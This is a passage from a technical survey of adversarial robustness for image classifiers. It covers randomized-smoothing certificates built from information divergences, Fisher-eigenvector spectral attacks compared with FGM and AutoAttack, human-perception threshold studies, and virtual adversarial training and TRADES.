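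Since f computes the label from the noisy image, and processing data cannot increase its Fisher information, the input Fisher matrix of the smoothed classifier has norm at most 1/σ² everywhere. The Fisher–Rao guarantee in the last section, ε√Λ < τ, requires a bound on Λ, the largest Fisher norm in the ball. Substituting 1/σ² for Λ shows that the label is safe within a radius of στ, where τ is again the distance from the output to a tie. With p = 0.9, τ is 0.927 and the certified radius is 0.464, which is smaller than 0.641.

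### A certificate from the KL divergence

By the data-processing inequality, applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Here f maps a noisy image to a label, so the divergence between the label distributions at x + δ and at x is at most ‖δ‖²/(2σ²).

Group the labels into two outcomes, the candidate and everything else. At the clean image the candidate has a probability of 0.9. An attack can succeed only if it lowers this probability to ½ or less. Among distributions that meet this condition, (½, ½) has the smallest divergence from (0.9, 0.1):

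½ ln(0.5/0.9) + ½ ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511.

The label is therefore safe as long as ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) < 0.511, or ‖δ‖ < 0.505 for σ = 0.5. Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence gives a threshold of 0.368 and a radius of 0.429. Both certificates are valid, so one can use the larger radius.

Li and colleagues had obtained a somewhat better radius in 2018 from the Rényi divergence, which Cohen and colleagues describe in an appendix. It has an adjustable order α and becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1:

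D_α(P ‖ Q) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α).

Between the two noise distributions it equals α‖δ‖²/(2σ²). With two outcomes, the argument used for KL gives the condition

α‖δ‖²/(2σ²) < −ln( 2 [½p^(1−α) + ½(1 − p)^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)) ).

In the running example, the best order is about 1.46 and raises the radius to 0.516. (The appendix prints the outer exponent as 1 − α instead of 1/(1 − α). This must be a misprint, because the radius would then shrink to zero as α approaches 1.)

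### Why KL falls short of the tight radius

Cohen and colleagues get their larger radius by asking which classifier would suffer most from the shift. Suppose we know only that f gives the candidate label to noisy copies of x with probability p. The density of the noise around x + δ, divided by the density around x, is

exp( (δᵀ(z − x) − ½‖δ‖²)/σ² ).

This ratio grows in the direction of δ and is constant in all perpendicular directions. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, the worst classifier puts its errors where the ratio is highest, so its decision boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to δ. After the shift, it gives the candidate a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Since this classifier is consistent with everything we know about f, no method that uses only p can certify a larger radius.

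The KL certificate uses only the size of the divergence, so it has to hold for every noise distribution within that divergence, including those that aren't shifted Gaussians. In the example, one such distribution comes from multiplying the density of the noise around the clean image by 5/9 wherever f is right and by 5 wherever f is wrong. Its KL divergence from the original is 0.511, and f is right under it with a probability of only 0.5. But no attacker can produce this distribution by changing the image, because it is not a shifted Gaussian. When the image is actually shifted by the KL radius of 0.505, even the worst classifier still gives the candidate a probability of 0.607.

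The hockey-stick divergence avoids this loss. For a threshold γ ≥ 1, it is

E_γ(ν ‖ ρ) = ∫ max(0, ν(z) − γρ(z)) dz.

Let ρ be the clean noise, ν the shifted noise, and S the region where f does not give the candidate label. Then

ν(S) ≤ γρ(S) + E_γ(ν ‖ ρ).

At ‖δ‖ = 0.641, the best threshold is γ = 2.27, which gives E_γ = 0.273. Since ρ(S) = 0.1, the bound is 0.227 + 0.273 = 0.500. The certificate therefore fails exactly at the Neyman–Pearson radius and holds for every smaller shift when γ is optimized for that shift. It reaches this radius because γ equals the likelihood ratio at the boundary of the worst region, while KL averages a function of the ratio over the whole space.

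The same type of inequality is familiar from differential privacy, where it limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. Lecuyer and colleagues used it in 2019 for the first certificate of this kind on ImageNet, but with a loose estimate of the divergence. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certificates compare as follows:

| Basis of the certificate | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|
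| Differential-privacy bound of Lecuyer and colleagues | 0.195 |
| KL, clean relative to perturbed | 0.429 |
| Fisher–Rao distance | 0.464 |
| KL, perturbed relative to clean | 0.505 |
| Rényi, best order | 0.516 |
| Hockey-stick, best threshold (equal to Neyman–Pearson) | 0.641 |

For Gaussian noise and ℓ2 perturbations, the information-geometric certificates are correct but unnecessary, because an equally simple formula gives a larger radius.

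### General f-divergences and other kinds of noise

Divergences become more useful when the worst region is hard to find. Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, treat arbitrary noise distributions. An f-divergence has the form

D_φ(ν ‖ ρ) = E_{z∼ρ}[φ(ν(z)/ρ(z))],

where φ is convex and φ(1) = 0. (The letter φ avoids confusion with the classifier f.) Choosing φ(r) = r ln r gives KL, and φ(r) = max(0, r − γ) gives the hockey-stick divergence. The Rényi divergence is not an f-divergence, but it is an increasing function of one.

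To certify an image, one first finds an upper limit B on the divergence between the clean noise and any noise distribution the attacker can cause. Let s(z) be 1 where f gives the candidate label, −1 where it gives a particular rival label, and 0 elsewhere. The certificate then comes from an optimisation over the unknown density ratio r(z):

minimise E_ρ[r s] subject to r ≥ 0, E_ρ[r] = 1 and E_ρ[φ(r)] ≤ B.

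If the minimum is positive for every rival, no allowed perturbation changes the label. Because s takes only three values and φ is convex, r needs only one value for each value of s. This reduces the problem from infinitely many unknowns, one for each noisy image z, to a convex problem with three, which is easy to solve. In the KL example with two outcomes, the solution at the limit is the distribution with density ratios of 5/9 and 5.

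*CRFL* (2021) applies this framework to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and some may try to plant a hidden flaw. It adds noise to the network's weights instead of its inputs and derives a closed-form KL certificate. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) adds noise to both weights and inputs. If the two noises are independent, only the shift of the input contributes to the KL divergence, because the weight noise has the same distribution for the original and shifted inputs.

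The general approach saves the most work when the noise is complicated. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) deals with attackers who tamper with the training data. The noise is a mixture over many combinations of changes, and its likelihood ratio is too complicated for a Neyman–Pearson test. Using that test would also require a new derivation by hand for each kind of noise or attacker, whereas the f-divergence method can construct the conditions automatically. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) had already stated smoothing guarantees in a general form, as a limit on a distance between two noise measures.

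The choice of noise also determines the shape of the certified region. If Laplace noise of scale b is added independently to each input value, a perturbation δ changes the density of the noisy input by a factor of at most exp(‖δ‖₁/b), where ‖δ‖₁ is the ℓ1 length of δ. If the other labels have a total probability of 0.1 at the clean image, they have at most 0.1 × exp(‖δ‖₁/b) after the attack. This stays below ½ for ‖δ‖₁ < b ln 5, so the prediction is certified within an ℓ1 ball of radius b ln 5, or about 1.61b. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) also provides certificates for discrete noise. *Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) extends the Rényi approach and studies how the guarantee depends on both the divergence and the noise.

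*Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) builds a similar framework on a variant of the Rényi divergence and does not restrict the type of added noise. Like the others, it relies on the data processing inequality, so its guarantees hold for any neural network.

### How far the certificates reach

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, using a smoothed ResNet-50 with 67% clean accuracy. They certified 37% at a radius of 1.0, with 57% clean accuracy, and 12% at 3.0, with 44% clean accuracy. More noise permits larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so one that classifies noisy images more accurately would improve these results.

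Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the confidence bound stays slightly below one, so the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million. The published results list 19% certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.5, but this is an error because the largest possible radius at that noise level is 1.91. The figure probably belongs to the network with σ = 1.

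Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can force abstentions with a perturbation smaller than the true robust radius by pushing the top two labels close to a tie.

High dimension causes the most trouble with ℓ∞ attacks, whose Euclidean length can grow with the square root of the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the length reaches the 1.74 mentioned earlier. If the candidate label has a probability of 0.9 under noise, certifying robustness at that length requires σ = 1.36, although pixel values range only from 0 to 1. For a 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph at 4/255, the length is 6.09, twice the largest radius that Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet.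 Even if the classifier labeled every noisy copy correctly, certification would require σ of about 1.6.

Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise, so an image with twice the resolution in each direction can take twice the noise and get twice the certified radius. The Euclidean length of an ℓ∞ perturbation also doubles, so higher resolution does not in itself make the ℓ∞ radius harder to certify. But recognising an object requires a certain resolution, and at that resolution the noise needed for the usual ℓ∞ radius hides most of the picture.

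The certified ball can also be much smaller than the region in which the label is safe. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues note in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* that existing certificates have nearly optimal radii but that the total region they certify can be arbitrarily small compared with the best possible one. For a linear classifier, smoothing certifies a ball whose radius is the exact margin, but the label is safe in the entire half-space on the input's side of the boundary. The paper's method enlarges the certified region without changing the noise.

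### Robustness to most perturbations

A certificate covers every perturbation within its radius. Probabilistic robustness (PR) is the probability that a classifier labels a randomly perturbed image correctly. Smoothing estimates this probability when the noise is Gaussian and the candidate label is the true one. A PR of 0.9 at σ = 0.5 therefore certifies the smoothed classifier to a radius of 0.641, but it guarantees nothing about the base classifier.

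In practice the two kinds of robustness can differ greatly. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) report that a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM images has a PR of 88.9% at a noise scale of 0.1, but an accuracy of only 0.01% under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

They propose a way to train for PR that uses two distributions over images. One describes random perturbations of the clean image, and the other, the "victim" distribution, gives more probability to images on which the classifier has a high loss. They prove a lower bound on PR that rises with the KL divergence between the two, minus the logarithm of the victim distribution's normalising constant. When one expands the KL divergence, this constant cancels and the bound becomes

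PR ≥ 1 − (average loss under the noise)/(smallest loss on any misclassified image).

This is Markov's inequality. When the classifier mislabels an image, it gives the true class a probability of at most ½, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or 0.693. An average loss of 0.1 therefore guarantees a PR of at least 85.6%, while an average loss above 0.693 may guarantee nothing.

Maximising the KL term in the bound therefore amounts to minimising the average loss on noisy images, which is how Cohen and colleagues train their base classifiers. The experiments do not include a network trained this way, although it would be the most informative comparison.

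The practical algorithm does something different. It searches for perturbations with a high loss and gives the most extreme ones slightly less weight. In an appendix, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir show that with large batches it follows the gradient of the entropic risk, averaged over a reweighted version of the data:

R_λ = (1/λ) ln E[exp(λ · loss)].

At λ = 0 this is defined as the average loss. As λ increases, large losses count for more, and in the limit R_λ reaches the largest loss the noise can produce. The appendix also proves the identity

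dR_λ/dλ = KL(p_λ ‖ p₀)/λ²,

where p₀ is the noise distribution and p_λ is the same distribution reweighted in proportion to exp(λ · loss). Integrating over λ from zero to infinity gives the difference between the worst-case and average losses. If the noise is uniform over a norm ball, the worst case is the inner maximum of adversarial training. Gaussian noise can reach every image, so its worst case covers the whole input space, which is far stricter than any norm-ball test.

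Suppose the loss is 0.05 for 99% of perturbations and 3 for the other 1%. The average loss is 0.080. The entropic risk is 0.108 at λ = 0.419 and 2.54 at λ = 10. The experiments use λ = 0.419, so for losses like these the objective is much closer to the average than to the worst case.

The results fit this. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with PGD training, the new method raises PR at a noise scale of 0.2 from 77.0% to 80.6% but lowers accuracy under PGD from 45.8% to 32.5%. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir call such decreases nominal, which is hard to accept for a loss of 13 points. The PR figures seem to cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. At a scale of 0.1, the PGD-trained network has a PR of 95.3% but a clean accuracy of only 82.0%, which would hardly be possible if PR covered all test images.

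Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, puts the probability on the data instead of the noise. Each image has an "escape energy", the size of the smallest perturbation that takes it to the decision boundary. If a norm measures the perturbation, this is the margin. The theory describes how the share of images with an escape energy below δ grows with δ, and it separates whether a vulnerability exists from whether a particular attack can exploit it. Huang describes its scope as structural rather than algorithmic, so it provides no new certificate. The theory requires a measure of perturbation size that satisfies the triangle inequality, as the Fisher–Rao distance does but KL does not. With the Fisher–Rao distance between Gaussian noise distributions, the escape energy is just the ℓ2 margin divided by σ.

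## Attack experiments along the most sensitive directions

Attack experiments test whether the leading eigenvector of the input Fisher matrix leads to adversarial examples that the ordinary loss gradient would miss.

### The one-step spectral attack

Zhao and colleagues call their method the one-step spectral attack. For an image x and a budget ε, it has three steps:

1. Find the leading eigenvector η of the input Fisher matrix G(x), for example by power iteration.
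2. If adding η to the image does not raise the loss, replace η with −η.
3. Rescale η to length ε and add it to x.

The second step is necessary because δᵀGδ is the same for δ and −δ, so the eigenvector determines a line but not which way to move along it.

They compared this attack with the fast gradient method (FGM), which takes one step of length ε along the loss gradient rather than its signs. They attacked a LeNet-5 on MNIST, a shortened VGG network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-152 on ImageNet. For each test image, they ran a binary search for the smallest step that changed the label. The fooling rate is the share of images on which an attack succeeded.

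| Dataset | Mean smallest ℓ2 step, FGM | Mean smallest ℓ2 step, spectral | Fooling rate, FGM | Fooling rate, spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.80 | 94.98% | 95.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 95.21% | 97.85% |
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |

The eigenvector shortens the step by 15% on MNIST, 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. On a 224-by-224 photograph, a step of length 0.47 changes a typical pixel value by about a third of an 8-bit level, so rounding would probably remove most of the attack when the image is saved as an ordinary file.

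Both one-step attacks are weak by later standards. RobustBench lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 0.00% robust accuracy in an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, which is less than half the average step that either attack needed. The networks differ, but the two attacks are clearly much closer to each other in strength than either is to a good iterative search. Zhao and colleagues, working before AutoAttack existed, also ran iterative versions that recomputed the eigenvector at each step, and plotted them against iterative gradient attacks.

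The transfer tests on MNIST, at ε = 2.0, applied perturbations crafted on one network to another. "Adv" marks networks trained on images perturbed with the fast gradient method (FGM).

| Network tested | Crafted on LeNet | Crafted on VGG | Crafted on LeNet-adv | Crafted on VGG-adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 100.0% | 62.0% | 88.5% | 82.2% |
| VGG | 53.6% | 100.0% | 76.9% | 74.5% |
| LeNet-adv | 27.9% | 17.8% | 100.0% | 90.0% |
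| VGG-adv | 15.1% | 29.2% | 94.2% | 100.0% |

Perturbations from ordinary networks fooled adversarially trained ones 22.5% of the time on average, while perturbations from adversarially trained networks fooled ordinary ones 80.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found this surprising and left the cause open. One possible reason, based on the account of robust and non-robust features, is that an adversarially trained network relies more on robust features, which ordinary networks also use, so a perturbation that changes those features should fool both.

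The adversarially trained networks also used smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The table has no results for a gradient attack, so it cannot show whether Fisher directions transfer better than gradients do. The 100% on the diagonal is also odd, because the same paper reports a fooling rate of only 90% on MNIST at the slightly larger ε of 2.1. The transfer rates may cover only images that had already fooled the source network.

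### Why the eigenvector adds little to the gradient

With two classes, the spectral attack and FGM are identical. G then has rank one, so its only sensitive direction is ∇h, the gradient of the logit difference. The loss gradient is also a multiple of ∇h, and the sign rule makes both attacks move the same way along it.

With more classes, let class 1 be both the true and the predicted class, and let s = 1 − p₁ be the probability left for its rivals. Write qₖ = pₖ/s for each rival's share of s, and dₖ = ∇(zₖ − z₁) for the direction in which rival k gains on class 1. Then

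loss gradient = s Σₖ qₖdₖ,

G = s Σₖ qₖdₖdₖᵀ − s² (Σₖ qₖdₖ)(Σₖ qₖdₖ)ᵀ,

where the sums run over the rivals. For a confident prediction s is small, and the second term of G is negligible. The gradient then follows the average of the dₖ, while the leading eigenvector is the direction in which their weighted squared components are largest. If one rival has almost all of the remaining probability, both reduce to that rival's dₖ, which is the gradient of a single logit difference.

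The difference disappears quickly in a three-class example. Class A has a fixed logit of 2, B has the logit 0.5 + x₁, and C has the logit x₂. At the origin the classifier predicts A, and the nearest decision boundary is at x₁ = 1.5.

| Logits multiplied by | Probability of A | Step needed along the gradient | Step needed along the eigenvector | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.736 | 1.75 | 1.57 | 1.5 |
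| 5 | 0.9994 | 1.505 | 1.500 | 1.5 |

In the first row, part of the gradient step raises the probability of C, which does not help B overtake A. Less of the eigenvector step goes toward C, and the step is 10% shorter. In the second row, B is twelve times as likely as C, and both attacks move almost directly toward B.

Even when the leading eigenvector and the gradient point in very different directions, the eigenvector need not give a better attack. If B's logit is x₁ instead of 0.5 + x₁, the two rival classes are equally likely at the origin. The gradient then points along (1, 1) and the leading eigenvector along the perpendicular direction (1, −1). A small step along the eigenvector gives a larger KL divergence than an equal step along the gradient, but both attacks need a step of 2.83 to reach the decision boundary, which is longer than the margin of 2.

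On ImageNet, where Zhao and colleagues estimated G from a sample of classes, the gap may have narrowed further. If every sampled class is the predicted class, the estimated matrix contains only that class's gradient, so its leading eigenvector is exactly the loss gradient.

The 15% reduction on MNIST is harder to explain, because a network that classifies over 99% of digits correctly is presumably confident about most of them. Rounding may partly explain it. When p₁ is so close to one that the computer rounds it to one, the term for class 1 drops out of the loss gradient, and the gradient then points in the wrong direction. The eigenvector depends less on that term.

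### A second step along a bent path

In *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations*, Tron and colleagues exploit the bending of the leaves of constant output with a two-step spectral attack:

1. Find the leading eigenvector of G at x, and give it length 0.6ε and the sign that lowers the probability of the predicted class more.
2. Move there and find the leading eigenvector of G at the new point.
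3. Give this second vector length 0.4ε, reverse it if it points back against the first step, and add it.

The derivation uses the curvature tensor, but instead of computing it, the algorithm recomputes G at the intermediate point for the same purpose. The total displacement never exceeds ε and is less than ε whenever the path bends. With a right-angled turn, the attacker would use only 72% of the allowed distance.

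Tron and colleagues first tested the attack on the XOR task, with a network of eight hidden units and 5,000 random points. The two-step attack changed more predictions than the one-step attack at moderate budgets. Its advantage was about twice as large in the central square from 0.4 to 0.6, where the leaves bend most, as in the whole unit square. But XOR has two classes, so the eigenvector is the gradient direction. The experiment therefore compares one gradient step with two, apart from the rule for choosing the sign of the second step. Any attack that recomputes its gradient would benefit from the same bending.

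They then attacked small convolutional networks on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, using AutoAttack's standard ℓ2 version as a second baseline. The fooling rate here is the share of predictions that the attack changes.

| Network and ℓ2 budget | One-step spectral | Two-step spectral | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU, 0.5 | 8.8% | 9.3% | 9.0% |
| MNIST, ReLU, 1.5 | 61.4% | 66.6% | 71.6% |
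| MNIST, ReLU, 3.0 | 97.0% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| MNIST, sigmoid, 0.5 | 12.6% | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| MNIST, sigmoid, 2.0 | 80.5% | 84.5% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.2 | 42.8% | 44.5% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.6 | 80.9% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.8 | 95.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% |

The second step helps most at intermediate budgets, by up to 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5. It helps less at very small budgets because the path is still nearly straight. Tron and colleagues attribute the shrinking advantage at large budgets to the breakdown of their approximations, but the one-step attack also leaves little room for improvement there. On MNIST at ε = 5, it already changes at least 99.8% of predictions.

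### Reading the comparison with AutoAttack

The paper's abstract describes the two-step attack as more efficient at all budgets. That is true compared with the one-step attack, but AutoAttack beats the two-step attack by up to six points at mid-range budgets. Tron and colleagues reply that AutoAttack's components take about 100 steps each, and that a fair comparison would also follow the curved path in 100 steps. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that geometry makes each step more useful, but only the strongest attack matters for measuring robust accuracy.

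Comparing attacks by number of steps also makes the spectral attack look more efficient than it is. Each computation of G takes one backward pass per class, so two steps on a ten-class network take about as much computation as 20 steps of PGD. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they would take about as much as 2,000 steps. The experiments omit the two most informative baselines, which would be PGD with two steps, to isolate the benefit of the eigenvector, and PGD with 20 steps, to match the computation.

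The spectral attacks' lead at small budgets also needs scrutiny. On the sigmoid network at ε = 0.5, even the one-step attack beats AutoAttack, by 12.6% to 11.0%. The loss is nearly linear in a small ball, so a hundred-step gradient search should at least match a single step. The reversal could arise because AutoAttack keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, while the two-step algorithm, as printed, has no such limit. Most of an MNIST image is black background at exactly 0, so an attack that may go below 0 has many more directions available.

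AutoAttack's results on CIFAR-10 are also surprisingly weak. It left 11.8% of predictions unchanged at ε = 0.6 and 2.5% at ε = 1.8, whereas ordinary networks on RobustBench fail completely at ε = 0.5. Small networks may be less sensitive, but gradient masking or a mismatch in input scaling could produce the same pattern. The two-step attack's lead of a few percentage points is therefore poor evidence that it finds anything AutoAttack cannot.

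All these attacks stay inside the usual Euclidean ball. The Fisher metric only guides the search, so a better Fisher attack would lower the measured robust accuracy without changing the definition of robustness. Tron and colleagues found that, at equal Euclidean length, AutoAttack usually made a larger maximum change to a single pixel on MNIST. They suggest that its images might be more noticeable on average, but they did not test this with observers.

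### Asking people what they can see

In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) tested whether people notice image changes most along the directions to which a model is most sensitive, and least along those to which it is least sensitive. They computed the Fisher matrix from the outputs f(x) of one layer rather than from class probabilities. They assumed that Gaussian noise of fixed size is added to these outputs, which gives the matrix J_fᵀJ_f, where J_f is the Jacobian of f.

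For an observer who sees only the noisy layer outputs, the smallest detectable distortion along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is at least β/√λ, where β depends on the noise and the viewing conditions. If people's thresholds are proportional to this limit, a distortion along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 must be 20 times as large as one along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 400 to be equally visible.

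Berardino and colleagues computed both extreme eigenvectors for six photographs. On each trial, an observer saw the original and a distorted version for one second each, in random order and separated by a half-second blank, and chose the one that looked more distorted. From 120 trials per distortion at varying strengths, they estimated the observer's threshold, the strength at which the observer would choose correctly 75% of the time. They scored each model by dividing the threshold for the predicted least-noticeable distortion by the threshold for the predicted most-noticeable one, and averaging the natural logarithm of this ratio. A score of zero means that people find the two distortions equally visible, and a score of 3 means that the thresholds differ by a factor of about 20.

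Ten observers viewed distortions from six layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects. The early layers predicted people's sensitivity better than the later ones. The distortions predicted to be most noticeable were easier to see when they came from deeper layers, but the ones predicted to be least noticeable generally were too. The paper gives the thresholds only as plotted points, so the ordering of the models is more useful than any single value.

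In a second experiment, 19 observers viewed distortions from models that Berardino and colleagues had fitted to human ratings of image quality. On images not used in fitting, a four-layer convolutional network with 436,908 parameters had a correlation of 0.86 with the ratings, and a 12-parameter model of early visual processing had a correlation of 0.82. But the small model did far better than the convolutional network on the threshold test, where the network did somewhat worse than even the early layers of VGG16. Local gain control, which scales a response by the brightness or contrast around it, accounted for much of the difference. The three small models that included it all did better than every layer of VGG16.

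These results are evidence against using a classifier's metric to measure visibility, especially the class-probability matrix G. The predicted threshold β/√λ is infinite when λ is zero, as it is for G in all but at most nine directions on CIFAR-10. If a large grey square were pasted onto a photograph and its components along those nine directions were removed, the result would still look much like a grey square, because an ordinary network's sensitive directions mostly look like noise. People would obviously see it, yet G gives it zero length to second order. Berardino and colleagues did not test G itself, but the decline in deeper layers of VGG16 also suggests that G would predict visibility poorly.

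Their score is also limited because it doesn't measure how accurately a model predicts the ratio of thresholds. A model that chooses a very visible direction and a nearly invisible one could score well even if it predicted a ratio of 1,000 where people show a ratio of 20.

### Distortions that tell models apart

Testing two distortions for every model takes many hours of observers' time. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, reduce the number to two for a whole set of models. For a pair of distortions u and v, they compute each model's log sensitivity ratio,

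ln( √(uᵀIu) / √(vᵀIv) ),

where I is the model's Fisher matrix at the image. They then choose the u and v for which this number varies most across the models. If one model is ten times as sensitive to u as to v, and another is half as sensitive, their ratios are 2.30 and −0.69, and a person's thresholds for u and v would quickly show which is closer. Multiplying all of a layer's outputs by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so it avoids the dependence on scale that distorts the Fisher norm.

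Feather and colleagues rescaled the two distortions until a given model was equally sensitive to both, then judged by eye whether the two also seemed equally visible, without measuring human thresholds. For four models of early vision, this suggested that the most complete model and the simplest one were closest to people. Berardino and colleagues had also found the most complete model best, but in their experiment predictions improved as they added components, so the simplest model came last. This disagreement suggests that informal inspection cannot replace a threshold experiment.

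Across 100 ImageNet photographs, the chosen distortions separated two convolutional networks, with AlexNet responding more to changes in textured regions and ResNet-50 to changes in smooth ones. This difference remained after training on images with altered textures. When Feather and colleagues included adversarially trained versions, however, the distortions separated the networks by training method instead. Most layers of the ordinary networks were more sensitive to what looks like unstructured noise, and most layers of the adversarially trained ones to smooth patches of colour and shading around edges.

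Adversarial training therefore changes which directions a network responds to most, and the new directions look more like parts of the picture. No one has tested whether they also match human thresholds. The ratios are local measurements, so they may not hold at the radii that attackers use.

An attacker could still replace the Euclidean ball with a measure of visibility, if that measure came from a separate model of human vision. Let H be that model's Fisher matrix. The attacker would then maximise δᵀGδ while keeping δᵀHδ below a limit, and the best small step would solve Gδ = λHδ. Feather and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses the same equation to find the distortions on which two models disagree most.

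Suppose G has the values 4 and 1 along two input directions, and H has the values 100 and 1. An attacker limited by Euclidean distance chooses the first direction, where the output responds twice as strongly, but one who must stay unnoticed chooses the second, where the ratio of G to H is 1 rather than 0.04. The 12-parameter model of early vision could supply H, although Berardino and colleagues tested it in only two directions on each of six photographs.

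## Training that keeps clean and attacked outputs close

Adversarial training gives a network attacked images together with their correct labels. A widely used alternative compares the network's outputs with each other instead. For each training image x with label y, the trainer searches the norm ball for the input x′ whose output distribution differs most from the output at x, and adds that difference to the ordinary loss:

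−ln p_y(x) + β · max_{x′ ∈ B(x, ε)} D(p(x), p(x′)).

Here D is a divergence or a squared distance between output distributions, and β is its weight. The first term rewards accuracy on clean images, and the second penalises changes in the output when an attacker alters the input.

Training with the penalty KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) can be close to ordinary adversarial training. If the network is already certain of the correct label, the penalty equals −ln p_y(x′), the loss that adversarial training uses. The two methods differ mainly on images that the network is unsure about or gets wrong, where the penalty keeps the attacked output close to the clean one regardless of the label.

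### Virtual adversarial training

This kind of training began as a way to learn from few labels, not as a defence. Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced it in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) and developed it further in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). The penalty uses the network's current output as a "virtual" label, so one can compute it on unlabelled images too.

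Finding the worst perturbation takes some care. The KL divergence is zero at the clean image and has no slope there, so an attacker who starts exactly at x gets no direction to follow. Miyato and colleagues use the second-order term instead, whose matrix is the input Fisher matrix G(x). They find its leading eigenvector by power iteration, without computing G:

1. Draw a random direction d of length one.
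2. Take a tiny step ξd, with ξ = 10⁻⁶, and compute the gradient of the KL divergence there. This gradient is approximately ξGd.
3. Rescale the gradient to length ε and use it as the perturbation.

One iteration was enough on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, where the test error was 14.18% with one, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and colleagues conclude that the largest eigenvalue must be much larger than the second. The low rank of G also helps, because a single multiplication by G removes the components of d along every insensitive direction, of which there are at least 3,063.

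For small ε, the penalty is about ½βε²λ_max(G), so virtual adversarial training directly penalises the Fisher norm. A random perturbation of the same length would penalise the average eigenvalue. On CIFAR-10, at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues are non-zero, so the average is at least 341 times smaller than the largest. Increasing the weight does not fully make up for this. On MNIST, random perturbations still did worse after Miyato and colleagues tuned the weight and averaged nine random draws per update.

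The method improved accuracy on clean images:

| Test error | Random perturbations | Virtual adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels, smaller network | 18.56% | 14.87% |

There is much less evidence on robustness. Miyato and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 networks only with virtual adversarial perturbations, the kind used in training. The network trained with these perturbations made far fewer errors on them than an ordinary network did, but the attack is weak because it takes only one step, based on a local approximation. An iterative search might still have found perturbations that fooled the network.

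### TRADES and its bound

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the idea into a defence called TRADES. They start from an exact decomposition:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of clean inputs that are classified correctly but lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their best-known CIFAR-10 network has 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Its natural error is therefore 15.08%, and its boundary error is at least 28.31%, since a stronger attack might find more failures.

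A classifier with lower natural error can have higher robust error. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes and has no natural error, but an attacker can move every input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has 50% natural error and 50% robust error.

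Neither error has useful gradients, so Zhang, Xing and colleagues bound them with a smoother loss. For two classes, let f(x) be a score whose sign gives the predicted label, let Y be +1 or −1, and let φ be the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(0, 1 − a). The theorem then says that

robust error − lowest possible natural error ≤ (E φ(f(X)Y) − its minimum) + E max_{X′} φ(f(X)f(X′)/λ),

for every λ > 0. The last term covers the boundary error for a simple reason. If some X′ in the ball has a different predicted label from X, then f(X)f(X′) is zero or negative, and φ is at least 1. Every image that contributes to the boundary error therefore adds at least 1 to the average.

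They prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution. To check how tight the bound is in practice, they trained networks to tell 1s from 3s in MNIST and found gaps of 0.006 to 0.007 between the two sides of the bound. They call these gaps very small, but the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the true value.

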